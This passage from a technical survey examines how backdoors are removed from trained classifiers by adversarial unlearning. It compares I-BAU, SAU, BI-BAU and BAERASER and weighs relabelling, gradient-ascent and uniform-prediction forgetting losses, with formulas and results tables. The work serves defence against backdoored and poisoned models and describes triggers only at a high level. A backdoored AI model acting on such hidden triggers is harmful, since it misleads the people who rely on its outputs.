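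The obvious algorithm alternates between the two problems, and it turned out to be unstable. Over 20 runs, ASR fell slowly and erratically. Part of the trouble is that the usual gradient for the outer step treats $\delta$ as a constant, which is justified only if the inner search has found the true maximum. In practice the search stops early. The method of Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU, therefore uses the full gradient:

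$$\frac{dH}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta} \approx -\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

The extra term accounts for how a change in the model changes the perturbation that the search finds. The result is called an implicit hypergradient.

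The toy loss $H = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with one parameter $\theta$ and a one-dimensional perturbation $\delta$, shows the effect. At $\theta = 2$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = 2$, and the worst-case loss, $\theta^2/2$, has slope 2. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta = 1$, the ordinary gradient is 1. The extra term is $1 \times (\theta - \delta) = 1$, which brings the total to 2. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the formula for $d\delta/d\theta$ strictly holds only where $\partial H/\partial\delta = 0$, and there the extra term is zero.

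On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced ASR from above 98% to between 3 and 18% for seven triggers, and clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. In an all-to-all attack, where the trigger shifts every class to the next one, Neural Cleanse left ASR at 83%, while I-BAU reduced it to 10% and lowered clean accuracy by six points. With only 100 clean images and one of the triggers, I-BAU reduced ASR to 4%, and clean accuracy fell by eight points. I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

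### Perturbations that fool both models

I-BAU did less well in later tests. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that it left an ASR of 63% for input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10 and 98% for a simple patch on Tiny ImageNet. I-BAU uses one perturbation for all images, which is a poor stand-in for a trigger that changes with the image. That doesn't explain the result for the patch, so I-BAU must have another weakness too.

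Their own method, SAU, gives each image its own perturbation but concentrates on those that could be surviving triggers. Suppose a triggered image fooled the original model and still fools the model under repair. Both models then assign it to the target class. A perturbation that fools only one of them, or sends them to different wrong classes, cannot be a working trigger of this kind. Wei and colleagues call the remaining cases, in which both models make the same mistake, shared adversarial examples. They prove that

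$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

$R_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the fraction of triggered images that the repaired model still assigns to the target class, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the fraction of images that some allowed perturbation can make it misclassify. $R_{\text{sub}}$ counts only shared adversarial examples for images on which the trigger originally worked, but it counts any misclassification for the other images. Reducing $R_{\text{sub}}$ therefore limits the backdoor without requiring the model to resist every perturbation.

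The inner search looks for perturbations that mislead both models and make their outputs agree. In the outer step, let $\tilde x$ be a perturbed image and $\tilde y$ the class that the original model gives it. If $\tilde y$ is wrong, SAU adds the loss

$$-\log\bigl(1 - p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\bigr),$$

where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability that the model under repair gives to that same wrong class. If both models classify a perturbed cat as a truck, this loss lowers the probability of "truck". It does not matter whether the model then answers "cat" or "dog".

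This may explain why the repaired model is sometimes less accurate on triggered images than on clean ones. For the blended picture trigger on Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.06%, but the repaired model classified only 25.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean images.

Targeting shared examples helps. In an ablation with the same trigger and dataset, ordinary adversarial training left an attack success rate of 38% and a clean accuracy of 46.4%, while SAU left an attack success rate of 0.02% and a clean accuracy of 51.5%. When Wei and colleagues kept the shared examples but trained the model to classify them all correctly, clean accuracy fell to 38.4%.

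The proof assumes that the trigger is among the allowed perturbations. SAU failed on Tiny ImageNet against the warping attack WaNet, whose largest pixel change averaged 0.348, while the search allowed changes of at most 0.2. It succeeded against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172. However, SAU also removed patch backdoors on both datasets, even though a white patch on a dark background changes pixels by almost the full range of brightness, so the size of the change does not alone determine whether SAU works. The likely reason, suggested by Qiao and colleagues' experiments, is that weaker patterns can activate the same backdoor, and unlearning them also affects the original trigger.

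### Unlearning as the last of three tasks

Neither method defines a complete repair. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to define one in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, partly because an attacker can often revive a backdoor by retuning the repaired model on a few poisoned images. They draw on continual learning, which studies models that learn one task after another. The central problem in that field is catastrophic forgetting, where learning a new task destroys what the model learned before, but a defender wants the model to forget the backdoor in this way.

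Zhu and colleagues describe the model's history as three tasks, clean, backdoor and unlearning, which produce the models $f_c$, $f_b$ and $f_u$ with parameters $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$. Actual poisoned training mixes the clean and backdoor tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues observed in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that models learn the backdoor within a few epochs and the ordinary task more gradually, so the natural order puts the backdoor first. Zhu and colleagues put the clean task first because, they argue, the two tasks barely interfere. This makes the clean model an earlier stage to which unlearning should return.

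Unlearning is complete, by their definition, if

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x) \quad \text{for all clean and all triggered inputs } x.$$

A repair that only replaces one wrong label with another does not meet the definition. However, the definition covers only the model's outputs on inputs that contain the attacker's own trigger.

To find out what kind of training achieves this, they measure forgetting as the squared change in the model's outputs, following *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020). They also replace the network with a linear approximation around its initial parameters $\theta_0$:

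$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model of training. The vector $\phi(x)$ stays fixed, so each task simply adds an update to the parameters. The difference between the repaired and the clean model is then

$$f_u(x)-f_c(x) = \phi(x)\cdot\bigl[(\theta_u-\theta_b)+(\theta_b-\theta_c)\bigr].$$

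Zhu and colleagues assume that the backdoor update has no effect on a clean input, so $\phi(x)\cdot(\theta_b-\theta_c)=0$. The unlearning update must then have no effect on clean inputs either. On a triggered input, it must cancel the backdoor update. They conclude that the unlearning task should directly oppose the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task.

A hypothetical model with two weights shows why both conditions matter. Let a clean image have $\phi = (1,0)$ and its triggered copy $\phi = (1,1)$, and let the output be the dot product of $\phi$ with the weights. After the clean task the weights are $(3,0)$, and both images score 3. The backdoor task adds $(0,2)$ to the weights, which raises the triggered image to 5 and leaves the clean image at 3. Adding $(0,-2)$ removes the backdoor's effect and preserves the ordinary task, because both images score 3 again. Adding $(-2,0)$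 also removes the backdoor's effect by returning the triggered image to 3, but it harms the ordinary task by lowering the clean image to 1.

Zhu and colleagues call their condition necessary, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient. With two weights, $(0,-2)$ is the only update that works, but a large network has many more weights than the defender has images, and many updates can produce the required outputs without reversing the backdoor update.

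### Finding the perturbations without a clean model

From this condition they derive two properties that a perturbed image $\tilde x$ should have:

$$f_b(\tilde x)=t, \qquad f_c(\tilde x)=y.$$

The backdoored model $f_b$ must assign a synthesised sample to the target class, and the clean model $f_c$ must still classify it correctly. These conditions are close to the definition of a trigger-like sample, but they do not require the same transformation to work on most images. An image with an ordinary adversarial perturbation that exploits some peculiarity of $f_b$ and does not transfer to $f_c$ also meets both conditions.

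The defender doesn't have $f_c$. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a blind inversion problem, which means recovering an unknown input from its output when the model connecting them is also unknown. Their method, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), borrows the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two estimates:

1. Use the current model as a stand-in for the clean one, and search for perturbed images with the two properties.
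2. Train the current model on those images with their true labels, which should make it a better stand-in for the next search.

The stand-in is poor at first because the repair starts from the backdoored model. A single model cannot assign the same image to both $t$ and $y$, so the early searches cannot fully meet both conditions.

The search maximises

$$-\ell\bigl(t,f_b(\tilde x)\bigr) - \ell_{\text{kd}} + \bigl\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\, w_b-w\bigr\rangle - \cos\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{k\pi}{2}\right).$$

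The first term rewards activating the backdoor. The distillation loss $\ell_{\text{kd}}$ keeps the current model's output on the perturbed image close to the true label and to the original model's output on the clean image. In the third term, $z$ is the feature vector that enters the final layer, and $w_b$ and $w$ are that layer's weights in the backdoored and the current model. The term rewards feature changes that line up with the difference between these weights, which estimates the backdoor's direction.

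The last term controls the angle $\beta$ between the change in features and the image's original features, and is largest at $\beta = 180^\circ - 90^\circ k$. With $k=1$, this angle is 90°, as the theory requires. With $k=0.2$, it is 162°, so the change points mostly opposite to the features that identify the image. If the target class is unknown, BI-BAU replaces the first term with $+\ell(y,f_b(\tilde x))$, which rewards any mistake by the backdoored model.

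The training step minimises

$$\ell\bigl(y,f_\theta(x)\bigr)+\ell\bigl(y,f_\theta(\tilde x)\bigr)+\frac{\gamma_1}{1+d_u}+\gamma_2 d_c, \qquad d_j=(\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_j(\theta_b-\theta).$$

Each $d_j$ measures how far the parameters have moved from the backdoored model. The Fisher information matrix $F_j$ weights parameters by how strongly they affect predictions, on clean images for $d_c$ and on perturbed images for $d_u$. The loss therefore encourages changes to parameters that matter for the perturbed images and discourages changes to those that matter for clean ones.

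BI-BAU follows expectation-maximisation only loosely. The first step should estimate a distribution of perturbed images, but the implementation finds only one perturbed version of each image, using 20 gradient steps and changing each pixel by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Results

Zhu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the clean training data as the reference set. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent. The BI-BAU column shows results for the version that is not given the target class. Refool uses a trigger that imitates a reflection, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern without changing any labels.

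| Attack | No repair | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 90.0 / 99.7 | 89.9 / 1.5 | 84.8 / 2.4 | 88.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended picture | 91.0 / 100 | 90.0 / 46.4 | 85.5 / 8.0 | 88.3 / 0.2 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 87.3 / 99.9 | 82.5 / 2.8 | 80.1 / 1.8 | 86.6 / 1.2 |
| Refool | 91.3 / 99.3 | 85.1 / 12.3 | 85.3 / 3.1 | 87.2 / 4.1 |
| Input-aware | 92.0 / 99.9 | 88.2 / 4.3 | 85.8 / 6.8 | 88.7 / 0.6 |
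| Hidden string | 88.2 / 99.1 | 84.2 / 9.6 | 80.7 / 12.1 | 85.3 / 1.4 |
| SIG | 88.8 / 99.4 | 85.8 / 93.6 | 82.6 / 35.2 | 78.3 / 0.5 |
| Narcissus | 91.2 / 99.8 | 88.7 / 99.7 | 85.9 / 10.3 | 82.3 / 2.2 |

BI-BAU is the only one of the three that keeps the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% against every attack. Clean accuracy falls by an average of about 2.6 points for the first six attacks, but by 10.5 for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus, both clean-label attacks. Differences of a few points mean little, because ASR for Narcissus is 9.9% in another set of results for the same setting.

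The version that is given the target class did slightly worse, with an average ASR of 4.8%, compared with 1.4% for the version without it, and almost the same clean accuracy. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because the first property it requires is that the backdoored model choose the target class.

BI-BAU has no advantage over trigger inversion on Tiny ImageNet. Across eight results, the same version of BI-BAU averaged 41.1% clean accuracy and 4.4% ASR, against 41.2% and 1.4% for the inversion method BTI-DBF. (The averages printed beside the eight BI-BAU results, 39.8% and 1.9%, do not match them.) On GTSRB, BI-BAU had a lower ASR than BTI-DBF, 3.5% against 6.9%, but also lower clean accuracy, 93.9% against 97.2%. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, BI-BAU reduced average ASR to 5.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.1% on average, and to 73.0% when the trigger was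 a blended picture.

An ablation over four attacks measured the effect of the added terms. Ordinary adversarial training reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 5.3% ASR. Adding only the terms that target the backdoor reduced ASR to 3.0% and clean accuracy to 80.8%. Also adding the terms that protect the ordinary task raised clean accuracy to 84.2% and reduced ASR to 1.6%. By these two measures, BI-BAU improves modestly on ordinary adversarial training, and most of its advantage appears only when the attacker retunes the repaired model.

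### Testing the premises

The linear approximation is most accurate for very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume an overparameterised network, while Zhu and colleagues apply the approximation to a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs and do not measure its error. The approximation is also in tension with their method, BI-BAU, which looks for features that the network acquired by training on the trigger. In the linear model $\phi(x)$ never changes, so training learns no new features. The theory is better read as a source of ideas for the loss terms than as a guarantee about real networks.

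The evidence for reordering the tasks is also limited. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on the clean data first and the poisoned data second, and got clean accuracy and ASR similar to those from ordinary poisoned training. They tested this only with the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, and they mixed ten poisoned images into the clean stage and 10% of the clean data into the poisoned stage. Rehearsing old examples is a standard way to prevent forgetting, so the result does not show that training on one task would leave performance on the other unchanged without rehearsal.

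Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the natural order, again with a patch trigger. After 10 epochs on the poisoned dataset and then 100 on clean data alone, the network had 91% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, compared with 94% and 100% when trained on both together. This result supports the view that later clean training leaves a patch backdoor intact, but the experiment did not test the reversed order.

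The most important premise is that the backdoor and clean tasks are orthogonal, and Zhu and colleagues accept that this fails for some attacks, including Refool, SIG and Narcissus. Even where orthogonality is said to hold, it may be only approximate, since Zhang and colleagues count angles of about 70° as orthogonal. When the two tasks overlap, opposing the backdoor update also disturbs the clean one, so the unlearning task cannot satisfy both conditions.

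In the linear model, reversing the backdoor update exactly would return the parameters to $\theta_c$, so overlap would do no harm. But the defender has to estimate that update. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) isolates the parameter shift by fine-tuning the model on triggered data, which is simplest when the defender has examples of the real trigger. BI-BAU has to estimate the shift from perturbations, and errors in the estimate can change parameters that the ordinary task needs.

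Zhu and colleagues deal with overlap by changing BI-BAU's settings to suit the attack. They use $k=0.8$ for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. For the last three attacks they also reduce $\gamma_2$, the weight on protecting the clean task, from 1 to 0.01 and raise the learning rate fivefold. Some of the accuracy loss on these attacks is therefore a deliberate trade-off. A defender who does not know the trigger would not know which settings to use. The choice matters because raising $k$ generally improves clean accuracy but also tends to raise ASR, especially for attacks such as Narcissus. The results in the table are therefore somewhat better than a defender could count on.

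An attacker can also create overlap on purpose. Zhu and colleagues modified two existing attacks so that training pulled the features of triggered images towards those of ordinary images from the target class. BI-BAU still reduced the attack success rates to 2.3% and 9.6%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75% in both cases.

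## Training objectives that break the link from trigger to target class

Once a defender has trigger-like samples, they must decide what the model should output for them. BI-BAU and most of the patch-based repairs train the model towards the true label. A defender can also use gradient ascent to lower the probability of the target class, without specifying which class should replace it, or train the model to give every class the same probability. The choice affects how quickly the backdoor weakens, how much the model's other behaviour changes, and how the repaired model classifies triggered images.

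### Three forgetting losses

Take a trigger-like sample whose true class is $y$, and let $t$ be the target class. The model computes a score $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The forgetting loss is the part of the training objective that acts on such samples. The three options are

$$L_{\text{relabel}} = -\log p_y, \qquad L_{\text{ascent}} = \log p_t, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k.$$

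Relabelling is ordinary training with the correct label. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the loss that the poisoned training data minimised. The uniform-prediction objective is the cross-entropy between the model's output and a distribution that gives every class $1/K$. Their gradients on the score $z_k$ are

$$p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y], \qquad \mathbf{1}[k=t] - p_k, \qquad p_k - \frac{1}{K},$$

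where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training lowers a score with a positive gradient and raises a score with a negative one.

Suppose a ten-class model classifies a picture of a cat that contains the trigger. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the target class, "truck", and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine classes.

| Forgetting loss | Gradient on "truck" | Gradient on "cat" | Gradient on each other class |
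|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 0.99 | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| Uniform prediction | 0.89 | −0.099 | −0.099 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Ascent has almost no effect at first because it runs the attacker's training step backwards. The model already fits the poisoned label almost perfectly, so that step has shrunk to nearly nothing. The order reverses as the probability of "truck" falls:

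| Probability of "truck" | Relabelling | Uniform prediction | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.99 |

At a probability of 0.10, "truck" is no more likely than a random guess, yet ascent pushes it down 90 times as hard as it did at the start. The ascent loss is −0.01 at the start and −4.6 when the probability reaches 0.01, and it has no lower bound. The uniform loss starts at 6.12 and cannot go below $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If the probability of "truck" falls below 0.10, the gradient of the uniform loss changes sign and pulls it back up.

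The slow start and the lack of a lower bound come from this particular formula, and other losses can lower the target probability without them. The SAU loss from the previous section, $-\log(1-p_t)$, has a gradient of $p_t$ with respect to the target score, which is 0.99 in this example, and the loss cannot fall below zero.

Whichever forgetting loss they choose, defenders usually add a preservation loss, which is ordinary training on the reference set $R$:

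$$L = \lambda L_{\text{forget}} + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} \ell\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr).$$

Wehbi and colleagues use the uniform loss with $\lambda = 3$ so that the preservation loss does not suppress the forgetting signal. The preservation loss acts mostly after forgetting has begun to damage clean predictions. If the model initially gives a clean reference image a probability of 0.95 for its true class, the preservation gradient on that score is −0.05, compared with $3 \times 0.89 = 2.67$ on the target score of the triggered cat. With ascent, the combined loss also has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it while the loss on clean images rises.

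### Relabelling: the Neural Cleanse repair

Relabelling directly trains the model to give the right answer for a triggered image. The defender doesn't need to know the target class, but does need the image's true label. That label is available when the defender stamps a reconstructed trigger onto a labelled photograph, but not when a generator produces the sample from random noise.

Wang and colleagues repaired their six backdoored models this way. They took 10% of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, a small set of faces), stamped the reversed trigger onto a fifth of those images, left the labels unchanged, and trained for one epoch. They also repeated the repair with the attacker's original trigger and with clean images only, for comparison. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

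| Model | Before repair | Reversed trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.5 / 99.9 | 97.7 / 0.6 | 97.8 / 0.3 | 97.4 / 93.4 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.9 / 0.1 | 90.1 / 0.2 | 92.0 / 95.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 6.7 | 97.9 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 95.1 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.4 / 6.1 | 97.4 / 1.4 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
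| Trojan Attack, square | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 | 79.6 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 10.9 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 71.4 / 97.6 | 78.8 / 0.0 | 79.6 / 0.0 | 79.5 / 0.0 |

In the first four models, the drop in ASR clearly comes from the triggered images, because the same amount of training on clean images left ASR above 93%. The reversed trigger works nearly as well as the original, although it leaves ASR a few percentage points higher in both face models. The largest loss of accuracy, 3.6 points on traffic signs, probably has little to do with unlearning the trigger, because training on clean images alone lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points.

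The last two rows are weaker evidence for relabelling, because training on clean images alone also removed most or all of the backdoor. The repair worked even though the reversed triggers matched the originals poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack retunes a few specific neurons, which ordinary training easily resets. The attack also lowers clean accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, which explains why accuracy rose after every repair.

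Relabelling also worked against several backdoors at once. When nine white squares in different positions all led to the same traffic-sign label, one round of inversion found only one of them, but three rounds of inversion and repair reduced the ASR of all nine to below 5%. When each of the 43 signs had its own backdoor, repairing with all the reversed triggers reduced average ASR to 2.83%. Repairing labels that the detector had wrongly flagged in two face models lowered accuracy by less than one point, whereas Arazzi and Nocera lost 22 points by unlearning all ten classes of a CIFAR-10 model. The accuracy lost to a false alarm therefore evidently depends on the model and the attack.

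### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

Gradient ascent needs the target class but not the true label, so nothing in its loss favours the right answer. It raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability. Suppose the model gives the triggered cat picture 0.99 for "truck", 0.006 for "automobile" and 0.001 for "cat". Ascent then raises the "automobile" score six times as fast as the "cat" score. If the scores moved independently, the gap would widen at every step, and the model would eventually classify the picture as an automobile. The same procedure would have restored the right answer if "cat" had been the runner-up.

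Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, use the term "trigger shifting" for an unlearning failure in which the trigger stops leading to the target class and starts leading to another. For example, if a trigger makes a two-class sentiment classifier call every review positive, lowering the probability of "positive" raises the probability of "negative". This is correct for the negative reviews that the attacker poisoned, but the model may now also call positive reviews negative when they contain the trigger. ASR counts only reviews outside the target class, so it falls to zero despite the new backdoor. To detect the shift, Zhao, Xie and colleagues insert the trigger into test texts of every class and measure accuracy. Their remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds and a term that stops the parameters from drifting too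 far.

Ascent is also hard to stop at the right moment. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, ascent on real triggered examples removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, even when they came from BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive repair. But continued training made the results worse, and with reconstructed triggers ascent often overshot, removing the backdoor while substantially reducing clean accuracy. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes frequent failures of ascent in data deletion to statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to keep. Triggered and clean images are dependent in the same way, since triggered images are ordinary images apart from the trigger.

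### BAERASER

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, present BAERASER, a method that recovers triggers and then unlearns them by gradient ascent. It first learns a distribution of triggers with the max-entropy staircase approximator of Qiao and colleagues. It runs this search for every class and keeps the patterns whose success rate passes a threshold. Gradient ascent then uses the class each pattern leads to as its label.

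Ascent alone caused obvious catastrophic forgetting in their tests, so they added two terms:

$$L = \alpha\bigl[\ell(y, f_\theta(x)) - \ell(t, f_\theta(\tilde x))\bigr] + \beta \sum_k \omega_k\,\lvert\theta_k - \theta_{0,k}\rvert, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\left\lvert\frac{\partial \ell(y, f_\theta(x))}{\partial \theta_k}\right\rvert.$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $\tilde x$ an image with a recovered trigger, $\theta_0$ the parameters of the backdoored model and $N$ the number of clean images. The bracket contains the preservation loss and the ascent term. The last term penalises changes to each parameter from its original value, with a weight $\omega_k$ that depends on how strongly the parameter currently affects the loss on clean images. BAERASER recomputes the weights at every step, so when unlearning starts to damage clean predictions, the gradients on clean images grow and the penalty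 gets stronger.

BAERASER's penalty resembles elastic weight consolidation, which *Illuminating the Black Box* (2025) presents as a remedy for the forgetting that ascent causes. Elastic weight consolidation uses the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$, where $F_i$ measures how much parameter $i$ matters to the earlier task and $\theta_i^*$ is its earlier value. Because the change is squared, small changes add very little to the penalty and large ones add a lot. BAERASER uses the absolute value instead, so the penalty grows linearly with the change in each parameter, which favours leaving many parameters exactly unchanged.

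Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 network on four datasets with three attacks: BadNets, the Trojan Attack, and IMC, which combines a backdoor with an adversarial attack. Each attack used triggers of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels, and the defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set's size. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, averaged over the nine combinations of attack and trigger size. Fine-pruning removes neurons and then fine-tunes the model. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored model to imitate a cleaner one. The relabelling column shows the repair by Qiao and colleagues, which fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images with recovered triggers.

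| Dataset | Before | Fine-pruning | NAD | Relabelling | BAERASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8 / 99.7 | 97.1 / 42.9 | 97.3 / 2.2 | 97.0 / 39.8 | 98.0 / 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.1 / 99.7 | 96.8 / 45.2 | 96.7 / 2.8 | 96.3 / 46.2 | 98.4 / 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 / 99.3 | 70.7 / 54.2 | 69.5 / 29.2 | 71.1 / 45.5 | 74.7 / 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8 / 99.2 | 45.0 / 65.6 | 32.4 / 32.9 | 45.3 / 49.3 | 48.3 / 7.7 |

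BAERASER has the lowest average ASR and the highest accuracy after repair on all four datasets, but the summary claims overstate its results. Liu and colleagues report that it lowers ASR by 98% with accuracy drops below 5%. Averaged over their results, ASR falls by 95 points and accuracy by 4.3 points. The average accuracy drop is that small only because the two easy datasets lose less than one point each, while CIFAR-10 loses 9.2 points and CIFAR-100 loses 6.5. The drop on CIFAR-10 also depends heavily on the attack, from 4.1 points for BadNets to 11.0 for the Trojan Attack and 12.5 for IMC.

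Some of the starting accuracies are also odd. The paper reports 99% for a ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, where about 95% is normal, and 84% on CIFAR-10, where well over 90% is normal. The CIFAR-10 models may have been poorly trained, which makes it harder to say how much accuracy a better model would lose.

Relabelling and ascent both start from the same kind of recovered trigger. On CIFAR-10, relabelling came close to BAERASER for BadNets, with an average ASR of 9.9% against 6.1%, but its ASR was still 58% for the Trojan Attack and 69% for IMC. The Trojan Attack result conflicts with Neural Cleanse, where relabelling nearly eliminated two such backdoors. Those backdoors were in large face-recognition models and mostly disappeared under clean training too, so the two results may reflect easier and harder versions of the attack. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the loss, since BAERASER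 also adds a parameter penalty.

Liu and colleagues also plot accuracy against ASR as unlearning proceeds. The curves steepen: each further reduction in ASR costs more accuracy than the last. Their results for different ratios $\beta/\alpha$, which set the strength of the penalty, show by how much. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 with 3 by 3 triggers:

| $\beta/\alpha$ | BadNets | Trojan Attack | IMC |
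|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.5 / 10.0 | 75.6 / 30.4 | 73.2 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 79.6 / 9.4 | 73.0 / 27.7 | 72.3 / 15.7 |
| 1 | 79.1 / 7.9 | 71.3 / 9.5 | 71.9 / 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 79.2 / 4.7 | 68.5 / 8.4 | 68.1 / 9.3 |
| 0.01 | 78.4 / 3.9 | 66.1 / 7.8 | 66.5 / 7.4 |
| 0.001 | 77.8 / 2.2 | 62.8 / 4.4 | 64.6 / 1.0 |

For the Trojan Attack, reducing ASR from 30.4% to 9.5% lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, or about 0.2 points per point of ASR. Reducing ASR further to 4.4% lowers accuracy by another 8.4 points, or about 1.7 per point. Liu and colleagues' claim that the accuracy drop stays below 10% even when ASR is almost zero holds for BadNets, but in the last row accuracy falls by about 20 points for the other two attacks. Part of the accuracy loss may come from the step size, because they fixed $\beta$ at 1 and changed $\alpha$, so a ratio of 0.001 multiplies the other two terms by 1,000.

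A strong penalty doesn't solve the problem either. At a ratio of 100, the Trojan Attack model still loses 8.5 points of accuracy, and its attack success rate is still 30%.

Liu and colleagues say they aim to return triggered images to their real labels, but their loss does not include those labels. They show example images whose predictions move to the correct class within eight iterations, which gradient ascent would achieve whenever the true class has the second-highest score. They report only clean accuracy and ASR and did not measure restored accuracy, so how often triggered images return to the correct class is unknown.

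### Uniform predictions

The uniform-prediction objective needs neither the true label nor the target class, so it suits samples generated from noise. It was used on other problems before it was applied to backdoor repair.

One of these is outlier detection, where a classifier should be unsure about inputs that belong to none of its classes. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers on their normal task while applying the uniform loss, which they credit to Lee and colleagues, to a large set of unrelated images. The formula is the same as Wehbi and colleagues', but with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images instead of 3. They chose 0.5 so that classification accuracy hardly changed. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that had to catch 95% of outliers, the false alarm rate on ordinary images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The test outliers came from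 sources that the classifier had not seen in training.

Data deletion methods also use a uniform target. *WSS-CL* (2025) applies one to the images a classifier should forget, and *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies one over the whole vocabulary at each token. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025) covers federated systems whose clients hold different features of the same examples, and defines true forgetting as maximum uncertainty.

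These three minimise a slightly different quantity from the loss above, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's output $p$ to the uniform distribution $u$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,u) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \ln K - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the output. Minimising it therefore means maximising entropy. (*Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* includes both an entropy term and a divergence term, which by this identity do the same job.) The cross-entropy version equals $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,p) + \ln K$. Both versions are lowest when every class has the same probability, but they treat a confident model very differently. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,u)$ on the target score is $p_t(\log p_t + H(p))$. In the ten-class example this is 0.07, compared with 0.89 for the cross-entropy, so a repair that uses the entropy version will start far more slowly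 against a strong backdoor.

The entropy version has the compensating advantage that it always lies between 0 and $\ln K$. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, compared this uniform target with unbounded ascent and with random relabelling, which assigns arbitrary labels to the examples to forget. They used each method to make a CIFAR-10 model forget a random tenth or half of its training images, and measured the average gap to a retrained model over four metrics. For a tenth, the gap was 3.2 points with the uniform target, 16.9 with ascent and 18.3 with random relabelling. For half, it was 10.7, 49.2 and 25.0. Ascent also varied widely between runs. With half the data to forget, its test accuracy averaged 42% with a standard deviation of 48 points, so some runs destroyed the model and others barely harmed it. Removing the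 conflict between the forgetting and preservation gradients before combining them reduced the gaps of the uniform target further, to 2.5 and 6.8 points.

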